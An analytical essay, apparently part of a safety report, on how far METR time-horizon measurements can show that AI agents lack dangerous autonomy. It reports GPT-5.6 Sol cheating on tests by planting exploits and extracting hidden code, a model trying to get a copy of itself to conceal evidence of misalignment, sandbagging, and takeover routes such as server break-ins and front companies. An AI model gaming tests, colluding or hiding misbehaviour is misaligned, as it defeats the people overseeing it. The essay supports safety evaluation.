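Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 12 leading models against their release dates. The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, which is nearly twelve doublings. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days. The 80% horizon doubled about as fast.

They were more confident in this trend than in the horizon of any one model. If the tasks in a suite happen to suit AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, and the doubling time hardly changes. This doesn't help the argument about dangerous autonomy much, because that argument compares the horizon itself with what a catastrophe would take, so a systematic error in the horizon biases its conclusion.

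By early 2026 the tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original figures took contractors eight hours or less. In January METR had released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks taking eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

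METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, software it had written itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. The move had little effect on the results, but the new tasks had a larger one. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though neither model had changed. METR had relied on the earlier, shorter estimate for GPT-5 when it concluded in August 2025 that the model posed no catastrophic risk by the routes METR considered. The longer estimate probably wouldn't have changed that conclusion, but the revisions show that a horizon depends on the set of tasks as well as the model.

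Time Horizon 1.1 still had no task longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that its measurements on that suite are unreliable above 16 hours. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added the TH2 tasks, the longest of which would take a person about 200 hours, or five working weeks. According to Newsroom America, the update also included more open-ended tasks, some of which test judgment.

Timing people on tasks this long is very hard. A single attempt at the longest would occupy an expert full-time for more than a month, and several experts would have to attempt it to show how much their times varied. The lengths of such tasks therefore have to rest largely on estimates. A horizon of about one working week, such as GPT-6 Astra's, is longer than any the older suite could measure and also rests largely on estimates.

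### What the number does not measure

The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take people, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for eight hours, and it doesn't necessarily break down after eight hours either. Agents work faster than people, which METR attributes mainly to their taking fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error, and they have less to look up. In recordings of 50 human attempts, Kwa and colleagues found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a large part of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

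A model can also run for much longer than its time horizon. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had worked on one job for about seven hours. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 86 minutes, and later at 101 minutes on the newer tasks.

"Human time" is also a newcomer's time, because METR's contractors know their field but have never seen the project before. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real jobs from METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The sample was very small, but if the ratio held more widely, an eight-hour horizon would correspond to between about half an hour and an hour and a half of work for someone who already knows the project.

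METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. We therefore can't use a model's horizon on software to predict how well it would launder money or talk an employee into handing over a password.

### From difficulty to coherence

A time horizon shows only that an agent can't reliably do tasks above a certain length. Premise 1 is about coherence, so to connect premise 2 to it, a defender of the argument also has to show that agents fail at long tasks because they can't stay coherent for that long.

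METR counts work as one task only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that loses track of its own work will probably fail at such a task.

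But a task can take an expert ten hours for other reasons. It may depend on one difficult insight, for example, and an agent that can't supply the insight would fail even if that were the first step. Two of the tasks that models found hardest for their length asked them to work out a hidden function when they couldn't test guesses freely. The problem there seems to have been the lack of easy feedback. In an even clearer case, agents had to add simple comments to ten files in METR's own code. This took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the agents failed in about 30 attempts, so the need to stay coherent for days can't explain their failure.

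Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (2023 version) | o1 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoned the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Made a mistake in reasoning or arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Planned badly or chose the wrong tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

The first two causes look most like a failure to see a task through, and they account for about two-thirds of GPT-4's failures and a little over half of o1's. The other causes could just as easily make an agent fail a short task. This gives some support to METR's view that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step. But it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because the sample was small, both models are long out of date, and an agent that submits unchecked work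 may only have a bad habit that more training would fix.

Success on a long task is also ambiguous. An agent that does a week of human work in an afternoon, with relatively few actions, hasn't shown that it could keep track of its plans while running for a week. This is only mildly reassuring, because some ways of causing a catastrophe may take only an afternoon.

The reason agents fail also determines which objections a defender has to answer. If agents mainly lose track of what they are doing, then dividing a large project among many agents, as Cotra proposes, should help a lot, and so should better note-keeping. If single hard steps stop them, dividing the project won't help much, but then the length of the plan isn't what prevents the catastrophe, and the defender has to answer Barry's objection about specialised skills instead. A defender could still argue that every route to catastrophe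 contains some step that is too hard for current agents, but would have to show this for each route separately, which a time horizon can't do.

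## How far the measured horizons can be trusted

A safety claim based on time horizons doesn't need exact figures. Someone who accepts METR's limit of 20 hours only has to show that a model's true horizon is below it. A test that overstates the model's ability doesn't undermine the claim, because the true horizon is even shorter than the measured one. The more serious error is understating the model's ability, since a dangerous model could then be judged safe.

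### The ceiling

A test suite's ceiling is the task length beyond which it has too few tasks to tell strong models apart. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking*. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, when it published the result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

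Claude Opus 4.6 had come close to the suite's ceiling in February. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the suite that were estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Its 12-hour horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping. It draws many random sets from its tasks, allowing repeats, estimates the horizon for each set, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the estimates. When a model solves nearly every task, its horizon depends heavily on which of the few tasks it failed are in the set.

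Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is 12 hours, but the interval runs from a little under half that to 66 hours, more than five times the estimate. The model's successes on shorter tasks rule out a very short horizon, but the suite has no task longer than 30 hours that could rule out a very long one. The upper end matters more for premise 2, and it is over three times METR's 20-hour limit. So by early 2026 the tests could no longer show that the best public model's horizon was below that limit, even though the best guess was still 12 hours.

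Kinniment and colleagues raised the limit on measurable horizons in November by using much longer tasks, but the title of their update still described capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Errors in the human times

Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured times, so the horizons of strong models depend on METR's estimates for the rest. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) checked its estimates on tasks that humans had also completed successfully. About four in five estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task that METR lists at 16 hours could therefore easily take 4 hours or 64.

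Even if these errors are random, they don't cancel out for the strongest models. The tasks with the longest listed times will include many that METR happened to overestimate, and a model that solves them gets too much credit. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to what they would be with no noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers the correction very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

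In November 2026 ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong that estimated how uncertainty in the human times affects the horizons and the doubling time. Random uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. But a systematic error, with all the human times off by as much as one person's typically differ from another's, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

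A systematic error of this kind is plausible because the horizon depends on which people METR times. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) acknowledged that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors. The same agents would have shorter horizons if measured against those engineers. But counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%, which nearly offsets METR's correction for noise. Simply multiplying the two corrections puts Opus 4.6 at about 10 to 11 hours.

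ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger contractors attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the times recorded for long tasks are shorter than a typical contractor would need, and METR has underestimated both the horizons of recent models and the pace of progress.

People also fail more often on longer tasks, so some critics think agents should not be held to the same success rate at every length. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for comparing agents with people instead, and says METR's fixed success rates probably understate progress. Its author concedes that horizons measured this way are very sensitive to which people are chosen. Using a stronger comparison group moved the estimated date for AI to match that group from early to late 2026.

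### Errors in the curve

METR tested how much stray failures on easy tasks distort the logistic curve by refitting it as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The failures had made the curve shallower, which moved the 80% point to shorter tasks and the 50% point to longer ones.

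Replacing the curve with reasonable alternatives reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR had also mistakenly used a setting that made all the curves slightly too shallow. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The choice of tasks can matter as much as the curve. METR has published about 15% of the suite, so a model could have seen those tasks in training. Leaving them out changed most models' horizons by 5–10% but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, including a problem that Opus 4.5 always failed and Opus 4.6 always solved. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR suspects Opus 4.6 is simply very good at this type of problem.

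| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (METR's estimate in March 2026) | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out the published tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out the published tasks and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these figures are within the original confidence interval or at its edge. They suggest that 12 hours was more likely too high than too low.

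A developer could also inflate a model's score without cheating. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, many of them from cybersecurity contests. Training a model on such contests could therefore lengthen its measured horizon considerably without making it much better at other work.

In October 2026 Fithian and Drew Nguyen reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as the time a human needs goes from 2 to 30 minutes. They inferred each task's difficulty from which models solved it, much as examiners work out which questions in a school test are hard. They then fitted a spline, a flexible curve, to show how difficulty changes with the time humans take.

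Nguyen and Fithian tested the spline on tasks left out of the fitting, and it predicted the models' results better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. The two methods gave almost the same answer for the strongest models, so the straight line's error matters much more for the history of AI progress than for a safety claim about a current model.

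Nguyen and Fithian also warn that tasks longer than 30 hours may not follow the same line. If Cotra is right that long projects are mostly made up of shorter ones, difficulty might level off again for these tasks. A small improvement could then raise a model's horizon from one week to several.

The 80% horizon is even less certain. METR's alternative curves mostly make it longer, by up to a factor of two, but Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's published 80% horizons are too long by about a factor of ten. Because statisticians disagree about whether such figures are too high or too low, a short 80% horizon is weak evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max didn't sabotage METR's tests.

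### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had run in its standard scaffold. On one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

The model's horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with these runs:

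| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Discard the runs | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count it as success | Over 270 h | None given |

The usual rule makes sense for measuring honest work, but it can understate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6, a model from February, and behind Mythos Preview. That would be a little surprising for a new model from a leading developer.

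Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks most informative about a strong model. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

Counting the cheating runs as successes overstates the model's skill at software, because the model found the answer instead of working it out. However, some of this cheating is relevant to a safety claim. An agent trying to escape from its developer's servers wouldn't have to follow any rules, and skill at finding flaws in its surroundings would help it. Still, a carelessly built test is much easier to exploit than a well-defended server. The 270-hour horizon is also nine times the length of the longest task in the suite.

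METR trusted none of the three figures. It concluded from other evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, and so would not enable fully automated AI research. Counting exploits as successes multiplied the model's measured horizon by about 24 or more, compared with only 1.4 for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Other models cheat too. Metavert reports that in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Any cheating that reviewers miss makes the measured horizons too long. METR also thinks the wording of tasks and scaffold prompts affects how often a model cheats, so better instructions might make future results easier to interpret.

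### Ability that the tests miss

Premise 3 could fail if the scaffold is poor. When METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. According to METR, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, where o3's horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 in Inspect. These differences are small next to the other errors, but evaluators built both scaffolds. METR also measures single agents, while developers have been experimenting with scaffolds that coordinate teams of agents.

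Even the computer that an agent works on can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that changing the resources given to the test environment could shift scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the top models.

Testers also limit how many tokens (fragments of words) an agent can read and write. AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's summary of the results, a task that takes a human one minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a one-week task takes billions. Each step multiplies the human time by 40 to 60, but the tokens by about a thousand. A token limit that is ample for a day-long task may therefore be far too low for a week-long one.

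A model can fail a long task because it runs out of tokens. One of AISI's cyber tasks takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could solve it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In simulated attacks on a corporate network and an industrial control system, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

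METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, which should limit the problem in its own tests. But an argument that models lack dangerous autonomy has to hold for an agent with far more computing power than the testers used. The need for computing power also holds back a rogue agent. If a week-long task takes billions of tokens, the agent has to find the computing power to produce them, and AISI found that each further gain in success on cyber tasks required doubling the budget.

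The horizons of public models can also lag behind those of developers' internal models. In early 2026 METR estimated that the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. Metavert reports that METR thought the companies' internal models probably had a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more and an 80% horizon of 3 to 4 hours. This gap matters most for sabotage inside an AI company, because the internal models would be the ones to carry it out.

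Testers can end up measuring a weaker model than the one people later use, as with Mythos Preview. METR's time horizon estimate of about 17 hours came from an early version. Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's note on modelling assumptions, later commented that this version seemed notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched in April.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect because a faked failure looks the same as a real one in the scores. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes no cases of sandbagging, but it does describe behaviour that would make it easier. The model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

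On METR's tasks, though, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules to raise its score, which is roughly the opposite of sandbagging. This is decent evidence that it wasn't hiding its general software ability, but weaker evidence that it wasn't hiding specific dangerous skills, because a model could try hard on ordinary tasks and deliberately fail only those it recognised as safety tests.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI caught and reported it, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR warned that if future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection, and that tests before release can't settle whether they have.

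### Safety claims and forecasts

Many of these errors barely affect a forecast. An error that is the same for every model only moves the date at which models reach a given horizon. A 2.3-fold error is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by about five months at METR's recent rate of one doubling every 129 days.

Errors that change with task length are worse for a forecast, because they alter the trend. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if METR systematically misestimated the lengths of long tasks, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. Moving to the 1.1 suite shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Moss found that four differently shaped trends fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

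A safety claim concerns a particular model, so a reliable doubling time is not enough. The defender has to compare the upper end of the model's interval, rather than the best estimate, with the limit of 20 hours:

| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | Upper end of interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 h | 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 10.4 h |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 12.8 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (cheating counted as failure) | 11.3 h | 40 h |
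| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 60.6 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 h | 55.1 h |

The first three models pass and the last three don't. (METR has slightly lowered the upper end for Opus 4.6 since March.) The intervals don't include systematic errors in the human times. If we also multiply each upper end by 2.3, only GPT-5 stays below 20 hours. If a model exceeds the limit, we can't conclude from its horizon alone that it is safe. That doesn't mean it is dangerous, since METR judged only that models up to that level were safe.

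Noise in the human completion times and shallow curves mostly make the strongest models look better than they are, so someone arguing that current models lack dangerous autonomy can tolerate them. Small token budgets, weak scaffolds, untested internal models and sandbagging are more serious because they lead to underestimates of ability, and no confidence interval accounts for them.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied partly on the long-term trend instead, which amounts to using a forecast as a safety claim. The trend is good evidence about what a typical new model can do, but a particular model can be well above it. By METR's estimates, Opus 4.6 had more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier.

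## From test tasks to real work

METR measures time horizons on tasks that give the agent a clear goal and the files it needs, and a program scores the result. Most work is not like this. If agents do much worse at ordinary work than on these tests, a measured horizon of one working week overstates what they could do in the real world. That would strengthen the case that current models lack dangerous autonomy, provided that carrying out a catastrophic plan is more like ordinary work than like the tests.

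### Messiness

METR calls this difference messiness. A task is messy if its goal is unclear, important information is missing, feedback comes late or never, or other people react to what the agent does. "Change this function so that these tests pass" is a clean task, while "Find out why customers are leaving and do something about it" is messy in all four ways. Nobody has said which customers matter, only colleagues know some of the relevant facts, a remedy may take months to show results, and competitors may respond to it.

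In its first time-horizon study, METR scored its longer tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as whether the environment changes by itself and whether a mistake is irreversible. The average task scored about 3 out of 16, and none scored above 8. METR thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of similar length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by roughly 8%. If that trend continued up to the research paper's score, most of the agents' success would disappear, but METR had no tasks messy enough to test this.

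The same study found that agents were improving about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which suggests that messiness delays progress rather than blocking it. But METR compared fairly clean tasks with very clean ones, and the gap in performance between clean and messy tasks may have widened since. Developers have achieved much of their recent progress with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results and so works best when a program can check the results immediately. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up similarly on tasks whose results are harder to check.

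### Judging the whole piece of work

Automatic tests cover only part of what people want from a piece of work. In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real jobs from large open-source software projects. The model passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the solutions METR reviewed could be added to the project without changes. They lacked documentation or proper tests, or the code was poorly written. METR estimated that an experienced developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to repair a typical solution that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole job would have taken. So the model had done a useful share of the work on the jobs where it passed the tests.

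That was a small study of a model that is now very old. The new tasks in METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, include some that no program can grade. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation, and in another they had to score philosophical arguments. Both tasks require expert judgment because feedback is slow. For example, the flaws in a badly designed evaluation may not show until somebody has spent weeks using it.

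Models did worse than people at scoring the arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, whereas a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". These results are slightly at odds, but perhaps an evaluation can be acceptable work without being one that METR would want to run. Models seem to be getting better at this kind of task, though METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to verify.

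In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models jobs that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. They marked the results against a rubric listing the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task to a model.

The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or revised each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The score therefore isn't the share of jobs the models could do, and they may have met mainly the easier requirements. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment.

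In one failure that is particularly relevant to autonomy, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much the tested models could write in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. It could easily do each step, but it misread the evidence of its own error, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has nobody to correct it.

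Epoch's test is also biased against the models. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that step. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that models can do, models will always fail most of the tasks that remain. Still, models newer than the October ones also fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

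Results on freelance work point to faster change. In 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's 240 real freelance projects to a professional standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls Fable 5.2's improvement on the index large and important, but notes that the cheaper Opus 5.5 still beats it on two benchmarks in which a judge assesses the finished work. A model can apparently become much better at difficult technical problems without producing work that people prefer.

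### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI studied the work that its own researchers give to coding agents. An AI classifier reviews the sessions, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and decides whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI excludes sessions with uncertain outcomes, which probably makes the agents look better than they are, because success is hardest to judge on messy tasks.

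In November, OpenAI published newer estimates of how often agents completed delegated tasks without anyone stepping in. The table shows these estimates as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The requirement that nobody steps in matters because an agent acting against its developer's wishes would get no help from the developer's staff. In data OpenAI published in September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October figures suggest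 that the qualifiers "well-defined" and "under human direction" matter a lot.

Success also varied greatly with the type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running a trained model). Both are technical work inside the same company, so a single time horizon for real work leaves out almost as much variation as a single horizon for test tasks.

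We can use METR's curve to turn OpenAI's success rates into approximate horizons. Suppose that every task in a row of the table has the length at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, which is about 2 hours 50 minutes for the first row and 5 hours 40 minutes for the second. The curves through those points give:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
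| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled roughly every five months, only a little more slowly than METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. With only two points to fit a curve to, and 80% horizons far shorter than any task in the table, the 80% figures could easily be wrong by a large factor. But the pattern is plausible, because agents can become much better at long tasks while continuing to fail at a minority of short ones.

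### Naam's critique

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such data discredit the best-known charts of AI progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares the horizons that benchmarks predict with those implied by OpenAI's data and by Google's data in the model card (the developer's published description of a new model) for Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam's benchmark measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Forecasters have used the relationship between ECI scores and METR's horizons to predict horizons for models METR has not measured. At 80% success, the horizon predicted for the same model is 33 times the one Naam finds at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google.

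The ratio is larger still if we compare the companies' data with the best model available anywhere. The ECI method gives that model a horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September. Naam's central estimates of the real-work horizon are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the ratios are 133 and 177. The 12 minutes is reasonably close to the 16 minutes from the curve above.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of 80%, since OpenAI's 50% horizon lengthened quickly.

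Naam discusses whether the ECI is the wrong measure, but the gap doesn't depend entirely on it. METR's update put the 50% horizon of GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, or one working week. If OpenAI's researchers were using models about that good in October, the test horizon was about 18 times the 2.2 hours estimated from their work. This comparison uses neither the ECI nor the 80% level.

Part of the remaining gap may arise because METR times newcomers to a project, while OpenAI's classifier may estimate the time for one of OpenAI's own researchers, who already knows the code. If newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long, as METR's contractors did on METR's own code, a job that takes a researcher 2.2 hours would take a METR contractor between 11 and 40 hours. The top of that range is as long as GPT-6 Astra's test horizon, so familiarity with the code could in principle explain the whole gap at 50%.

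Familiarity with the work probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two horizons, because that comparison covered only a few jobs and we don't know whose speed the classifier had learned to estimate. But it affects what we should conclude about risk. An agent that had escaped onto unfamiliar computers would be a newcomer, as would a person sent to do the same thing, so METR's longer horizon is the fairer measure of what the agent could do. An agent doing sabotage within its developer's own code would be competing with people who know the code well, so the shorter horizon is more relevant.

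Another reply to Naam is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for a result that the data cannot support, or forget to give the agent access to a file. METR tries to include only tasks that someone can solve. Even a small share of impossible tasks makes the 80% horizon much shorter. The invented agent A has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. Suppose that 15% of its tasks, whatever their length, are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all its tasks, it has to succeed at 0.80 / 0.85, or 94%, of the possible ones. According to the curve, it can do that only on tasks of up to half an hour.

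The impossible tasks therefore cut the 80% horizon to a quarter of its original length, although the agent's ability is the same. The 50% horizon falls much less, from 8 hours to 5.6. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could also explain why OpenAI's 80% horizon hardly moved while the 50% horizon more than doubled.

The benchmark figure in the ratio is also doubtful. Moss argues that METR's published 80% horizons are about ten times too long because of how METR fits its curve. If so, curve fitting accounts for a factor of about ten in Naam's 33, which leaves a factor of about three for the difference between tests and real work.

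The growth rates are also hard to interpret because researchers keep changing what they delegate. OpenAI found that researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks as the year went on. If the tasks got harder even within each length range, the success rates understate how much the agents improved. The Rundown AI points out that researchers may also have learned which jobs agents do well and chosen those, in which case the rates overstate the improvement. Separating these effects would require testing each new model on the same set of real tasks.

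Naam's critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Some evidence suggests that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured improvement on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times Anthropic's historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But this is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's models do on messy tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't settle the question.

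Real-work horizons are probably several times shorter than test horizons, but Naam's figure of 33 is not a reliable number to divide by. METR's 20-hour limit refers to a horizon on tests, and METR chose it in the belief that tests overstate what agents can do elsewhere. A defender of the safety argument would therefore count the gap twice by cutting a model's horizon from 40 hours to 2.2 because real work is messy, then concluding that the model is safely below 20.

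### What a catastrophic plan resembles

Some steps in a takeover are closer to METR's tests than to ordinary work at OpenAI or Epoch AI. Breaking into a server, for example, has a clear goal and gives quick feedback. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the longer tasks in METR's early suite came from hacking contests. There is therefore little reason to lower a model's time horizon to account for the messiness of real work when judging whether it could carry out a technical attack.

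Deceiving institutions is very different because an agent may not find out whether the deception is working. Suppose that an agent sets up a false company to pay for its servers. It learns at once that the bank has opened an account, but not that an employee has flagged the account for review. If it hears nothing for a month, it may have succeeded, or investigators may be collecting evidence. It can't rerun the month to test another approach. GPT-6 Astra's error in Epoch's pilot experiment would be serious here, because an agent that mistook a frozen payment for a technical fault might keep using the account.

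Similarly, METR wrote in March 2025 that the agents of the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. An executive assistant's tasks are individually easy, but they involve other people's preferences, incomplete requests and replies that may never come. An agent that dealt with banks and landlords under a false identity would face the same difficulties, as well as people with a reason to be suspicious.

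However, a dangerous agent wouldn't have to meet an employer's standards. Code that a project's maintainers reject for lacking documentation will still run, and a fraudulent email can work even if its layout falls below Epoch's design standards. When agents fall short on work judged as a whole, only the flaws that would make a harmful plan fail or expose it are relevant to danger. Sabotage inside an AI company is an exception, because the harmful change usually has to get past a reviewer, and careless work would attract attention.

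An agent might also avoid the messy steps. If it can break into servers and use them without permission, it may not need a company or a bank account, at least until someone removes it. Anyone who defends the argument by pointing to messiness therefore has to show that every plan leading to catastrophe includes a messy step that the agent can neither avoid nor get a person to do. That claim is fairly convincing for plans in which the agent has to survive for months while people look for it, but less so for a fast cyberattack.

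In automated AI research, people already do the messiest part. OpenAI reports that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and that people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Researchers interviewed for the November study criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. Even so, such agents can evidently be very useful to people with good judgment. Each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day in October, and the median respondent to a survey of 101 people would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to frontier agents for three months.

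The weakness could still slow this route down. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, separates two kinds of judgment in AI research. One is judging whether an improvement found in a small experiment will hold at full scale, which researchers can check by running the larger experiment. The other is judging whether what they measure matches what they want, which is much harder to check. In ronbodkin's model, if the second kind improves only a sixth as fast as the first, AI that outperforms the top human experts arrives 20 months later. The inputs are guesses, but the result illustrates how a lasting weakness in judgment could postpone the danger from automated research without preventing it.

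## How errors compound over a long task

The more steps a task needs, the less likely an agent is to complete it, because each step can go wrong through poor judgment or a simple slip. This effect, called error compounding, is the usual explanation for why agents that handle hour-long tasks fail at much longer ones, and so for why premise 2 should hold. Its strength depends mostly on how well an agent can recover from its mistakes.

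### The simple model

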